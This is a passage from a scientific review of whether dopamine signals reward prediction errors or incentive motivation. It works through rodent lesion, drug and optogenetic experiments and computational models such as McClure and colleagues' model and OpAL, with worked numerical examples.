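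"Wanting" is harder to isolate. How fast a rat runs to food, or how hard it works, depends on what it has learned and how well it can move, as well as on attraction. Pavlovian-instrumental transfer removes some of these complications by training the cue and the response separately:

- In one stage, a light comes on and food follows. The rat has no working lever.
- In another stage, pressing a lever produces food. The light stays off.
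- In the test, the lever is available and the light comes on from time to time, but no food arrives.

If the rat presses more while the light is on, it cannot be repeating a habit of pressing in the light, because it has never earned food that way. It also isn't pressing to switch the light on, as in conditioned reinforcement, since the light comes on whatever the rat does. A simple actor-critic agent would not show this effect, because its actor would never have learned that pressing is better in the light than in the dark.

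### Rats and mice without dopamine

Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to remove up to 99% of the dopamine from rats' nucleus accumbens and neostriatum. Rats with this much damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food in front of them and starve unless someone feeds them. Yet the rats' facial reactions to sugar and to bitter quinine were normal. These reactions also changed normally after taste-aversion training, which pairs a taste with illness so that rats learn to dislike it, and the sedative diazepam enhanced the rats' "liking" as it does in intact rats.

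These results are strong evidence against the pleasure theory but much weaker evidence against the prediction-error account, because the brain could learn a taste aversion by another route. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (Long and Masmanidis, 2025) also describes a general problem with lesions. The striatum reorganises its connections in the days and months after losing its dopamine, so a change in behaviour may reflect the reorganisation instead of the missing signal. Long and Masmanidis are among the critics who think dopamine's main role is to drive learning.

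Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, studied a kind of learning closer to the one in dispute. They tested mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine in a T-shaped maze with food as the reward. Before the test they gave the mice caffeine, which roused them without involving dopamine, as the commentary *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) explains. On a later day they gave the mice L-dopa, which restores dopamine function, and the mice's behaviour then showed that they had learned where the food was.

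The mice had no dopamine while they were learning but had it back during the test, so this design separates learning from acting on what has been learned. The result rules out the idea that all learning about rewards requires dopamine, but it does not rule out a more limited role. A mouse can find food in a T-maze by remembering a place, which a model-based system could do without δ. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that mice of this kind regained instrumental conditioning when researchers restored dopamine signalling to the dorsal striatum, but the mice may have needed dopamine either to learn the response or only to perform it. Long and Masmanidis consider the claim that dopamine has no part in learning "difficult to defend", and Steinberg and colleagues' experiments, in which stimulation changed behaviour a day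 later, support their view.

### Amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens

If dopamine makes a cue motivating, raising dopamine during a transfer test should increase the effort that the cue triggers. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested this in rats in 2000. The rats learned to press one of two levers for sucrose pellets. Separately, with the levers locked, a light on that lever came on for 30 seconds and three free pellets followed, 50 times in all. A comparison group received the same number of lights and pellet deliveries, but at unrelated times.

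Before each test, the researchers injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine transmission, into the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Each rat received three doses and a drug-free injection, each on a different day. No pellets arrived during the tests, and the light came on five times whatever the rat did.

The light increased pressing on the sucrose lever but not on the other lever, and its effect grew with the dose of amphetamine. In percentage terms, amphetamine affected sucrose pressing about four times as much with the light on as with it off. Without the light, the drug mainly caused a small increase in pressing on the lever that had never delivered anything. In the comparison group, the light did not change the drug's effect. In another group, which had learned that a sound signalled sucrose, amphetamine more than doubled pressing during the sound. Attraction to a lit lever could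 not explain this group's behaviour, because the sound came from a loudspeaker. In a separate experiment with eleven rats, the same doses did not increase "liking" reactions to a bittersweet solution and, if anything, slightly reduced them. Morphine in much the same place does increase these reactions, so the measure could have detected a rise.

A learning theorist can reply that amphetamine changed what the rats learned during the test. Each time the light came on without pellets, it should have produced a negative error and lowered the light's value. Extra dopamine might have offset the error and kept the value high, as stimulation seems to have done in Steinberg and colleagues' extinction experiments.

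A rough calculation suggests that this is not enough. The rats in the loudspeaker group heard the rewarded sound four times per test. Suppose that V starts at 1, that pressing is proportional to V and that α is 0.2. Without the drug, V would be 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 at the four sounds, an average of 0.74. If amphetamine stopped the decline completely, the average would be 1, an increase of about a third, whereas pressing more than doubled. A faster learning rate would close the gap, but α would have to be nearly 0.5, and the sound would then have lost almost all its value by the end of the first test. Amphetamine might also do more than offset the negative errors and push V above 1. But this could not happen before the first sound had come and gone, so pressing during the first sound would be the best evidence, and the researchers analysed totals. (Experiments on salt appetite and on rats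 sensitised to amphetamine make the same argument more sharply, by testing a cue before any relearning is possible.)

The rats returned to their ordinary rate of pressing as soon as the light went off. If the drug had instead reinforced the act of pressing, they should have kept pressing faster than usual between lights.

The explanation that dopamine acts through learning is stronger when dopamine is high throughout training. Mutant mice with chronically raised dopamine pursue a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice and show no extra "liking" for it, but they also learn the task faster. Their faster running could therefore come from stronger "wanting", better learning or both.

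du Hoffmann and Nicola (2016), in *Activation of Dopamine Receptors in the Nucleus Accumbens Promotes Sucrose-Reinforced Cued Approach*, used drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Their rats had as much food as they wanted at home and responded to sucrose cues in clusters, with several approaches in a row and then several cues ignored. The drugs made the rats more likely to enter the responsive state and less likely to leave it. Because such a drug acts on the receptors whether or not anything surprising has just happened, it is a poor imitation of δ, which has to arrive at the right moment. The result suggests that the general level of dopamine activity affects motivation, although the rats could still earn sucrose during these tests and so could still learn.

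### Blocking dopamine

Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, blocked dopamine receptors instead. Sixteen hungry rats learned that sucrose arrived at random moments during a two-minute sound, and separately learned to press a lever for sucrose. In the transfer test, after an injection of salt solution, they pressed the lever and visited the food port more often during the sound. After flupenthixol, which blocks the two main families of dopamine receptor, the sound increased neither behavior.

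Flupenthixol also made the rats less active in general, so they might have been too sluggish to respond. Wassum and colleagues argue against this because rats with a low baseline rate of pressing did not show a significantly smaller response to the sound. But the correlation between baseline pressing and response had an R² of 0.18, or an r of about 0.42, which is not negligible and would often miss significance with sixteen animals. Their second experiment is better evidence against sluggishness. When only slightly hungry, rats on flupenthixol visited the food port about as often as undrugged rats, but the drug prevented the increase in visits that came with greater hunger.

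The second experiment also measured "liking" and learning in the same animals. Rats trained to work for sucrose three hours after a meal then received it free, either at the same interval after a meal or after 23 hours without food, and with or without flupenthixol. Wassum and colleagues used licking rate to measure how good the sucrose tasted. Hungrier rats licked faster, and the drug made no difference (p = 0.95). The next day, with the drug gone and no sucrose available, rats that had tasted sucrose while very hungry worked harder for it, whether or not they had been on flupenthixol at the time. They had therefore learned the sucrose's new value while the drug was blocking the increase in port visits.

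The evidence for "no effect" in these comparisons is moderate. Wassum and colleagues calculated that the data made the absence of a drug effect three to four times as likely as its presence. They also tested the rats soon after the injection, so the blockade may not have been complete, and licking may be less sensitive to the drug than approach is. A learning theorist can accept the result anyway, because a rat that tastes sucrose when hungry can learn what sucrose is worth to it and use that knowledge to plan, without changing a stored value that δ has to train.

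Flupenthixol greatly reduced port visits during a cue, but in the experiment on second-order conditioning, researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds at a cue and the rats went to the food port as readily as before. The light removed one burst, whereas the drug blocked the effects of both bursts and background dopamine for the whole test. Most of the evidence for incentive salience comes from drugs, lesions and mutations, and its proponents accept that these methods usually cannot distinguish the effects of bursts from those of background dopamine.

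### Cues paired only with dopamine stimulation

In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) tested whether dopamine alone could make a neutral cue attractive. They used optogenetic stimulation, which can produce precisely timed dopamine bursts. Their rats received no food or other reward in training. In each of the 25 trials per session, a light and a tone came on together for seven seconds, and a laser stimulated the rat's dopamine neurons for the last five. Control rats received the same cues and stimulation, but more than a minute apart on average.

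The paired rats began to move when the cue came on, and with training they usually moved before the laser started. The control rats did not respond to the cue, and the laser alone did not make them move.

What the cue made the rats do depended on which neurons the laser had stimulated. When these were in the ventral tegmental area, the rats approached the light. In a later test without the laser, they also pressed a lever that only switched the cue on. When the neurons were in the neighbouring substantia nigra, the rats moved faster at the start of the cue but turned in circles instead of approaching it, and they did not work to switch it on. Saunders and colleagues then targeted neurons according to where they send their dopamine:

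| Origin and destination of the stimulated neurons | Response to the cue | Worked for the cue? | Worked for the stimulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral tegmental area to the core of the nucleus accumbens | Approached it | Yes | Yes |
| Ventral tegmental area to the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens | None | No | Yes |
| Substantia nigra to the dorsal striatum | Moved vigorously, mostly in circles | No | Yes |

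The obvious reply is that the laser acted as a positive prediction error or as a reward, the rats learned that the cue preceded it, and the cue acquired value. Saunders and colleagues' recordings fit this interpretation well. The cue came to evoke its own burst of dopamine activity, and when they omitted the laser, activity dipped at the moment the laser was due. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) similarly reports that stimulation of dopamine axons replaced natural rewards in a learning task with mice, and describes this as support for the standard prediction-error model.

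But a single learned value cannot explain the results in the table. The three groups worked about equally hard for the stimulation itself, so in a model with one V, all three cues should have become valuable and attractive, but only the first did. If the bursts were errors, they must have trained different things in different places, including an attraction to the cue in one circuit and a tendency to move in another. This is the arrangement in which the same kind of error trains a second store alongside V.

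The results of Saunders and colleagues also differ from those of Sharpe and colleagues, whose rats would not work for a cue that had preceded dopamine stimulation. Saunders and colleagues mostly used five-second stimulation and gave their rats nothing else to learn about, which may explain the difference. They found that a five-second train of stimulation produced a response about as large as drinking sucrose did, although the pattern of activity was artificial.

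In both studies the researchers applied the stimulation during training, so neither shows that the burst at a cue draws the animal towards that cue. Saunders and colleagues' closest evidence is that rats started moving sooner on trials with a larger burst at the cue, but this was a correlation, and burst size accounted for only 14% of the variation. *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026) reports that when mice could choose between a fat solution and either cocaine or dopamine stimulation, bursts at the cues forecast which reward each mouse preferred. Prediction-error theory also predicts such correlations, since both the error at a cue and an animal's choices should follow learned value.

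### Bursts of natural size

Long and Masmanidis add that researchers may have exaggerated dopamine's immediate effect on behaviour by stimulating too strongly. They cite a 2018 experiment in which Coddington and Dudman compared the dopamine response to artificial stimulation with the response to a natural reward. Stimulating the substantia nigra made mice move only when the response was about five times the natural size, and stimulating the ventral tegmental area did not make them move at all. Stimulation that produced a natural-sized response in either region was still enough to make the mice prefer the place where they received it. In recordings by Long, Masmanidis and colleagues, dopamine release strongly and rapidly affected striatal neurons only when it exceeded three to four times the amount released after a reward.

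A 2020 experiment compared learning and performance in the same mice. After a cue, the mice licked in anticipation of a reward. Silencing dopamine neurons just after the reward, when an error should update the prediction, greatly reduced this licking. Silencing them during the anticipatory period, when dopamine should be supplying motivation, had a modest effect for neurons in the substantia nigra and no significant effect for those in the ventral tegmental area. Silencing part of the motor cortex had a larger effect during the anticipatory period than after the reward.

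*Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* reports a third experiment, in which dopamine stimulation at the time of the reward could create and maintain reward seeking, but stimulation in place of a cue could not start it, even at more than natural strength. This is weaker evidence against the idea that dopamine makes cues wanted than it seems, because incentive salience has to attach to a stimulus and there was no cue. Stimulation without a cue also had no visible effect in Saunders and colleagues' control rats. A fairer test would strengthen or weaken the dopamine burst while a real cue is present.

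Long and Masmanidis acknowledge that overstimulation is not a problem in experiments that silence dopamine neurons, several of which have altered reward-seeking movements, though often only on some trials. Their argument also concerns only effects within about a second, so slower changes in dopamine might still make an animal more or less ready to respond.

### Silencing the burst at a cue

The 2025 preprint *Dopamine supports reward prediction to constrain reward seeking* describes a test of this kind. Rats learned cues that predicted reward with different probabilities, and the researchers measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where Saunders and colleagues had created attractive cues. A rat could respond to a cue by performing a learned action to seek reward or by checking the place where the reward normally arrived.

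Cues that made an imminent reward very likely evoked a large burst of dopamine, and the rats checked for the reward. The rats tended to seek instead after cues that made an imminent reward unlikely, which evoked less dopamine. The researchers then used light to inhibit the dopamine release at the cue, which increased seeking and reduced checking. If the burst supplied the motivation to seek, inhibiting it should have reduced seeking.

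The rats behaved as though the cue had become a weaker predictor of imminent reward. But in the experiment on second-order conditioning, silencing the burst disrupted neither the expectation of food nor visits to the food port. These findings are compatible if the burst helps an animal act on a prediction stored elsewhere in the brain, but that would not explain why visits to the port changed in only one of the experiments.

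The preprint counts most strongly against the version of the incentive-salience hypothesis in which the dopamine burst at a cue is the wanting itself, and a larger burst means more effort to obtain the reward. It also counts against McClure and colleagues' proposal, because the cue with the higher learned value produced less reward-seeking.

Supporters of both could answer that seeking food by pressing a lever competes with checking the food port. A rat with its head in the port cannot press the lever, so a strong attraction to the port would reduce pressing. *The Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex Uses Reward Predictions* (Halbout, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process, in which cues for imminent reward normally suppress seeking and send rats to the goal. When the reward loses its value, the suppression lifts and the same cues can invigorate seeking. On this view, dopamine at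 the cue still makes the place where the reward is due attractive. But pressing in a transfer test is then no longer a simple measure of "wanting", and anyone who defends the hypothesis this way needs to say in advance which behaviour a stronger attraction will increase, because otherwise either result would count as confirmation.

The evidence better supports a version of the hypothesis based on slower changes in dopamine. Flupenthixol and amphetamine act for much longer than a burst, and they changed seeking in the direction that the hypothesis predicts. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* likewise reports that inhibiting the dopamine inputs to the nucleus accumbens with a drug partly suppressed cue-driven lever pressing. The preprint's method, by contrast, removed only the burst. Background dopamine may energise seeking while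 the burst narrows behaviour to the most likely source of reward. *Nucleus accumbens D1-receptors regulate and focus transitions to reward-seeking action* reports that blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the core of the nucleus accumbens made rats' actions less precise but no slower to start, which offers some support for the second half of this idea.

A slow change in dopamine cannot by itself explain why one cue is more attractive than another, because it is present whichever cue appears. Amphetamine increased pressing for sucrose mainly while the light was on, and only in rats for which the light had been paired with sucrose. A general rise in dopamine must therefore have amplified something those rats had already learned about the light.

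## Models in which one dopamine signal both teaches and motivates

The simplest explanation is that the amphetamine amplified the light's learned value. A rat would then need to store only one quantity, and dopamine could affect behaviour both when a prediction error changes that quantity and when the rat decides what to do. McClure and colleagues built such a model in 2003. They argued that much of the apparent conflict between the two theories of dopamine comes from their different vocabularies.

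### One error, used twice

Their simulated rat lives in a maze with five positions: a start box, three stretches of corridor, and a goal box where it receives a reward of 1. It stores a value for each position. At each moment it considers one move, towards the goal or away from it, and works out the prediction error that the move would produce. It accepts the move with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(\delta - b)}}$$

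Here m sets how sharply the rat discriminates between good and bad moves, and b stands for a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Without the drug, b is 0. If the rat rejects the move, time passes and it considers another. Once it has moved, it updates the value of the position it has just left:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(\delta - b)$$

The drug appears in both equations because dopamine in the model immediately affects whether the rat accepts a move and gradually changes the values from which the rat computes later errors.

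Suppose the rat is in the middle of the corridor, at a position with a learned value of 0.6. The next position towards the goal has a value of 0.8 and the one behind has a value of 0.5. With γ at 0.9, a step forward would produce an error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12, and a step back an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.15. If m is 3 and the rat considers both directions equally often, the choice rule gives these results:

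| | No drug (b = 0) | Weak blockade (b = 0.2) | Strong blockade (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a step towards the goal | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Chance of accepting a step away from it | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Moves considered per step taken | 2.0 | 2.9 | 20.5 |

In this model, a sudden loss of dopamine slows the rat without impairing its sense of direction. Under strong blockade, the rat takes about ten times as long to move, even though its stored values are still 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. About 60% of its steps go towards the goal without the drug and 68% with it.

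### Rats that stop running but still drink

McClure and colleagues used strong blockade to simulate a 1996 experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp. Ikemoto and Panksepp trained rats to run along a one-armed maze to a bottle of sucrose solution, then either blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens or injected the inhibitory transmitter GABA into the ventral tegmental area, where the dopamine neurons are. The rats moved about less in the start box and ran much more slowly, but when carried to the bottle, they drank a normal amount in 30 seconds.

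With b set to 1, the simulated rat also ran much more slowly, but the model does not explain the drinking. Licking leads to reward, just as running does, so the same equations should suppress it. McClure and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest assuming that eating and drinking are automatic enough to be unaffected by the drug. They also think the result is awkward for the original incentive-salience hypothesis, which treats consumption as a sign of "wanting".

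They also simulated the gradual slowing that led proponents of incentive salience to add a second step to their theory. In 1978 Roy Wise and his colleagues gave rats low doses of pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, and let them run to food. The rats ran normally on the first day. In a second session a week later, they slowed from trial to trial, much like undrugged rats that no longer found food at the goal. A simple movement problem cannot explain the slowing, because the drugged rats ran normally at first.

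In the model, the slowing is a form of extinction. A well-trained rat expects the food, so δ is 0 when the food arrives. With the drug, the receiving neurons get a signal of −b instead, the same kind of signal that a missing reward would produce, and V falls. McClure and colleagues set b to 0.2 and 0.4 for the two doses, and their simulated rats slowed over trials as the real ones had. The model has an advantage over the original incentive-salience hypothesis because it explains this slowing without an extra step.

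The equations have an awkward long-term consequence, though. Suppose b stays at 0.2 and the rat only ever moves forward. The value of the last stretch of corridor settles at 0.8 instead of 1, because the reward then produces an error of 0.2, which cancels b. The loss accumulates further back:

| | Start box | First stretch | Second stretch | Last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled value without the drug | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
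| Settled value with b = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The rat now expects very little in the start box. But the choice rule depends on δ − b, and every forward step now produces an error of 0.2, so δ − b is back at 0, its value before the drug. Taken literally, the equations predict that a rat kept on a steady low dose will eventually run at its old speed, even though it still expects little. The simulation, like the experiment, covered only a few trials on each of two days, too few to test this prediction.

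The calculation also leaves unclear which quantity in the model is incentive salience. McClure and colleagues define it as expected future reward, which is V. But δ moves the simulated rat, and they also describe δ as indicating how desirable a contemplated action is. The difference hardly matters for a cue that arrives unannounced, since δ is then γV. It does matter in the corridor, where V is highest just before the goal but a step that the rat fully expected to take produces a δ of 0 at any position. So the model stores only V, but the motivation comes from δ, a temporary signal computed from V.

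Storing only one value, V, makes the model simple but leaves some findings unexplained. Saunders and colleagues paired three cues with dopamine stimulation. Rats worked about equally for the stimulation in each case, but only one of the cues became attractive. A single V does not explain this difference. A stored V also cannot change at once when the animal's bodily state changes. Yet Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that dopamine release at a food cue fell soon after rats had eaten their fill, without further pairing of the cue with food.

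### Separate weights for and against an action

Collins and Frank (2014), in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, kept the idea that dopamine acts during both learning and choice, but their model stores more. It is an actor-critic agent whose critic learns a value in the usual way. The actor stores two weights for each action, G ("Go") for the evidence in favor of taking it and N ("NoGo") for the evidence against.

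The division between Go and NoGo follows the anatomy of the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons. Go corresponds to striatal neurons that promote actions and have mostly D1 dopamine receptors, through which dopamine increases their activity. NoGo corresponds to neurons that suppress actions and have mostly D2 receptors, through which dopamine reduces their activity. A rise in dopamine therefore strengthens Go's influence and weakens NoGo's.

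The critic's prediction error changes both weights, in opposite directions:

$$G \leftarrow G + \alpha_G\, G\, \delta$$

$$N \leftarrow N - \alpha_N\, N\, \delta$$

Each weight changes in proportion to its current size. Suppose both weights start at 1, both learning rates are 0.2, and an action twice produces an error of 0.5. G rises to 1.10 and then 1.21, in growing steps, while N falls to 0.90 and then 0.81, in shrinking steps. After many trials, the G weights differ most among good actions and the N weights differ most among bad ones.

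When the agent has to choose, it combines the two weights into a single score for each action:

$$\text{Act} = \beta_G G - \beta_N N$$

The agent is more likely to choose an action with a higher score. β_G and β_N depend on the dopamine level when it chooses, with high dopamine raising β_G and lowering β_N. The critic's value is used to compute the errors that train G and N, but it does not enter the score.

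The balance between β_G and β_N affects the agent's preferences only because of the multiplication in the learning rule. If each error simply added to G and subtracted the same amount from N, N would always equal 2 − G, and the score would become (β_G + β_N)G − 2β_N. Shifting the balance from β_G to β_N would then lower every action's score by the same amount and leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Collins and Frank confirmed in simulations that preferences do not shift in a version of the model without the multiplication.

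### A change of mind without new learning

Collins and Frank applied the model to a 1996 experiment in which rats chose between two arms of a T-shaped maze. One arm held four food pellets behind a barrier that the rat had to climb. The other had no barrier and held either two pellets or none. Healthy rats climbed the barrier. Rats that had lost dopamine in the nucleus accumbens mostly stopped climbing when the other arm held two pellets, but they still climbed when that arm was empty, so they were evidently still able to get over the barrier.

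An example with invented weights shows how the model produces this result. After training, the four-pellet arm has G = 2.2 and N = 0.4. In the simulation, the agent learns about the barrier separately, as an action with a penalty, so the barrier has its own weights, G = 0.7 and N = 1.3. Climbing the barrier to reach the four pellets therefore has the summed weights G = 2.9 and N = 1.7. The two-pellet arm has G = 1.5 and N = 0.6, and the empty arm has G = 0.7 and N = 1.3.

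The learned weights now stay fixed, and only the dopamine level changes. At a medium level, with β_G and β_N both at 2, the climb scores 2 × 2.9 − 2 × 1.7 = 2.4 and the two-pellet arm scores 1.8, so the agent usually climbs. At a low level, with β_G at 1 and β_N at 3, the climb scores 1 × 2.9 − 3 × 1.7 = −2.2 and the two-pellet arm scores −0.3. The agent now usually avoids the barrier, because the learned cost is multiplied by 3 and the learned benefit only by 1.

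| Dopamine at the time of choice | Score for climbing | Score for two pellets | Score for the empty arm | Chance of climbing, against two pellets | Chance of climbing, against the empty arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (β_G = 3, β_N = 1) | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Medium (β_G = 2, β_N = 2) | 2.4 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 65% | 97% |
| Low (β_G = 1, β_N = 3) | −2.2 | −0.3 | −3.2 | 13% | 73% |

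In this model, changing the dopamine level can reverse a preference, and restoring dopamine would immediately restore the old one because the agent has neither learned nor forgotten anything. In McClure and colleagues' model, by contrast, a drug slows the rat but barely affects which way it goes.

Collins and Frank cite a study that similarly separated choice from learning in people with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine. The patients learned which symbols tended to bring reward, and the researchers varied their medication only afterwards. Patients medicated during the test chose better among the rewarding symbols. But the effect was smaller than in studies where patients were medicated during both learning and the test, which suggests that dopamine also affects what people learn.

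Optogenetic experiments in rodents also separate teaching from motivating, and show that the same neurons can take part in either, depending on when they are active. In one experiment, stimulating D1 neurons just after a choice made the animal more likely to repeat that choice later, while stimulating D2 neurons made it avoid the choice. In another, stimulating D1 neurons on one side of the brain during the choice pushed the animal towards the action on the opposite side, and stimulating D2 neurons pushed it away. The size of this effect depended on which actions had recently been rewarded, so the stimulation did not simply force a movement. Collins and Frank reproduced both results by modelling stimulation after the choice as an addition to the error and stimulation during it as a 20% increase in the corresponding β.

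### When poor performance becomes bad learning

The two roles can also interfere with each other. In a 2012 experiment, rodents had to balance on a rod that turned faster and faster. Animals that first tried this while on a dopamine-blocking drug did badly. After the drug wore off, they still learned more slowly than animals that had never seen the rod. Animals that had received the drug away from the rod did not show this slower learning.

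Collins and Frank reproduced this result by changing only the balance between β_G and β_N, without changing the learning rates. Low dopamine made the simulated animal slow, so even a correct step often came too late and ended in a fall. Each fall produced a negative prediction error, which lowered G and raised N for a correct action. When dopamine returned to normal, the animal had to unlearn those weights before it could improve. A drug that affects only motivation can therefore have a lasting effect on what an animal has learned, so finding such an effect does not show that the drug acted on learning directly.

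Collins and Frank also criticise McClure and colleagues' model. On their reading, dopamine in the model sets how sharply the animal discriminates between options, so low dopamine should make it worse at choosing between two poor ones. But unmedicated Parkinson's patients are relatively good at avoiding bad options. The objection does not quite apply to the equation above, which subtracts b from the error and does not change m. However, that equation does not explain the patients' behaviour either, because b lowers every value in the same way and so does not favour avoidance.

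Their own model sets the dopamine level at choice by hand, so it does not explain why dopamine rises when a particular cue appears. It also leaves out dopamine's effects on the critic. Because G and N are weights on actions, the model does not explain why a rat approaches and gnaws a lever that earns it nothing. One risky prediction worth testing is that an animal that learns with high dopamine and chooses with low dopamine should perform close to chance, because it will rely mainly on the weights it trained least.

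### Dopamine levels that follow value

Both models suppose that dopamine at the moment of choice affects what an animal does next. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan tested this in rats. When a light came on in one of several holes, the rat could put its nose there to begin a trial. After a sound, it chose left or right. Each side delivered a sugar pellet with a probability of 10, 50 or 90%, and these probabilities changed without warning. A click signaled each pellet, which the rat then collected from the other end of the box.

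When pellets had been frequent, the rats started new trials sooner. In samples taken each minute from the nucleus accumbens, dopamine rose and fell with the rate of reward more closely than any of the other 18 chemicals measured. In faster measurements, dopamine climbed in steps through each trial as the rat got nearer to a pellet. In all six rats, this climb matched the learned value in a reinforcement-learning model better than δ.

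The Michigan group proposed that the level of dopamine signals V and that sudden changes in the level signal δ. In McClure and colleagues' model, by contrast, dopamine carries the error and only the stored weights hold the value. If a pellet is certain after the click, the value then is 1. If the rat expected little beforehand and the value was 0.25, the level jumps by 0.75. If it expected a lot and the value was 0.75, the level jumps by 0.25. Researchers usually measure dopamine relative to the level just before a trial, so they would see a bigger burst for a more surprising pellet under either model. When the Michigan group compared consecutive rewarded trials, the peak stayed about the same and the starting level rose, at least when rewards had recently been scarce. If dopamine carried only errors, the starting level should have stayed steady and the peak should have fallen.

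They then used light to stimulate dopamine neurons for half a second, which produced a rise about as large as an unexpected pellet does. The effect depended on the timing:

- Stimulation at the moment of the left or right choice made the rat more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial. It did not make the rat start the next trial sooner.
- Stimulation when the light came on made rats that were not already waiting at the holes start that same trial sooner, after a median of 2.16 seconds instead of 2.64. It did not change which side they chose on the next trial.

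Inhibiting the neurons had the opposite effects. The faster starts are some of the best evidence that a brief dopamine signal can motivate, because the rat set off within a second or two, before the trial had an outcome it could learn from. Long and Masmanidis's objection to unnaturally strong stimulation applies less here, since the researchers matched the natural size of the signal. However, the effect was modest, and the detailed timing came from only four rats. Stimulation also made the rats more likely to set off but did not make them run faster.

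The proposal that changes in the dopamine level serve as errors also runs into a problem at the end of the trial. Value is close to 1 just before the rat eats and low again just afterwards. The full equation gives an error of 0, because the reward received makes up for the fall in value. The change in value alone is close to −1, and the researchers did see dopamine drop while the rats ate. If synapses learned only from changes in dopamine, every expected pellet would therefore produce a negative error. To avoid this, either some other signal has to indicate that the reward has arrived, or learning has to stop at that point.

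### Release without firing

If dopamine release follows value, the firing of the neurons that release it might be expected to follow value too. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019) tested this in much the same task in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*. They recorded 27 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, identified as dopamine neurons by their responses to light, and separately measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

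The dopamine neurons behaved much as prediction-error theory predicts. They fired in bursts at the light, at the sound and at the click that announced a pellet, and the burst at the click was larger when pellets had been rare. They signalled missing pellets only weakly, if at all. Their background firing was the same whether rewards were frequent or infrequent. Dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens showed the same bursts, but it also rose as rats approached the starting hole and the food, even though the neurons did not fire more then. Early in a trial, release was higher if recent trials had been rewarded, even while the rat held still waiting for the sound.

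Mohebi and colleagues concluded that bursts of firing promote learning, while some local mechanism in the accumbens adjusts dopamine release to supply motivation. On this view, both functions depend on dopamine in the accumbens, but different mechanisms drive its release. Joshua Berke, who led the work, argues that the distinction is needed because animals often work for rewards when nothing surprising is happening, and may work harder as the reward gets closer. An error signal should be absent then.

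The conclusion depends on comparing a small sample of neurons with the combined release from many. Mohebi and colleagues used a tracer to estimate that at least a fifth of the dopamine neurons in the area they recorded project to the accumbens core, so their sample almost certainly included some of these. They could not rule out that a group of neurons elsewhere fires in proportion to value. They recorded from the lateral part of the ventral tegmental area, and other researchers have since reported gradual increases in activity, usually called ramps, in dopamine cell bodies in the medial part.

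Researchers have not established the local mechanism either. The leading candidate was a group of striatal neurons that release acetylcholine, which can trigger dopamine release directly. Calcium levels in these neurons rise together with dopamine as a rat approaches reward, and Mohebi, Collins and colleagues (2023) argued in *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation* that the neurons drive the dopamine increase. But *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors* reports that the firing of these neurons follows the rate of reward no better than the firing of dopamine neurons does.

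### Ramps as errors

Some theorists think the ramps are prediction errors after all. This seems odd at first, because errors should disappear once an animal has learned a task. One way they could persist is through forgetting. Suppose a rat loses a tenth of every stored value between trials, and its values are otherwise stable. The learning on each trial must then replace exactly what the rat has lost:

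$$\alpha\,\delta = 0.1\,V$$

With α at 0.5, δ is 0.2V at every step. If γ is 0.9, the last three positions before a reward of 1 have values of 0.49, 0.67 and 0.91 and errors of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.18. The error rises in proportion to the value, so a recording of the ramp alone cannot show whether dopamine carries value or error. Another explanation for the ramp is that the animal's internal map of the route is distorted, which makes value rise faster near the goal than it would from discounting alone.

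Moving the animal abruptly would distinguish a value signal from an error signal. If an experimenter shifted it from the first of those three positions straight to the third, a value signal would step up from 0.49 to 0.91 and stay there, while an error signal would jump to about 0.29 and then fall back to 0.18. This is difficult in a real maze but easy in virtual reality. Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, designed virtual-reality tasks in which errors and values behave differently, and concluded that the ramps are errors.

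Mohebi and colleagues had already argued against the idea of a distorted map. In their rats, ramps grew within a short run of rewarded trials while the responses to reward cues shrank. A fixed distortion should not change so quickly, and a pure error signal should presumably not grow in one place while shrinking in the other. Their argument is weaker against forgetting, which makes the ramp proportional to value and so also predicts steeper ramps when rewards are frequent.

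The retrospective account of learning offers a third explanation, and it predicts that ramps depend on how closely trials follow one another. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes a test of this prediction in mice. Dopamine ramped when the gap between trials was short but not when it was long, both with tones and in virtual reality. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the value account, which predicts a ramp in both cases because the approach and the reward are the same.

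If Kim and colleagues are right, the ramps no longer count as evidence for a separate motivational signal. Dopamine would still matter for motivation, because the Michigan rats set off sooner when the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons. Their account would favour something closer to McClure and colleagues' model, in which the motivating signal is itself a reward prediction error.

### Attraction and memory in fruit flies

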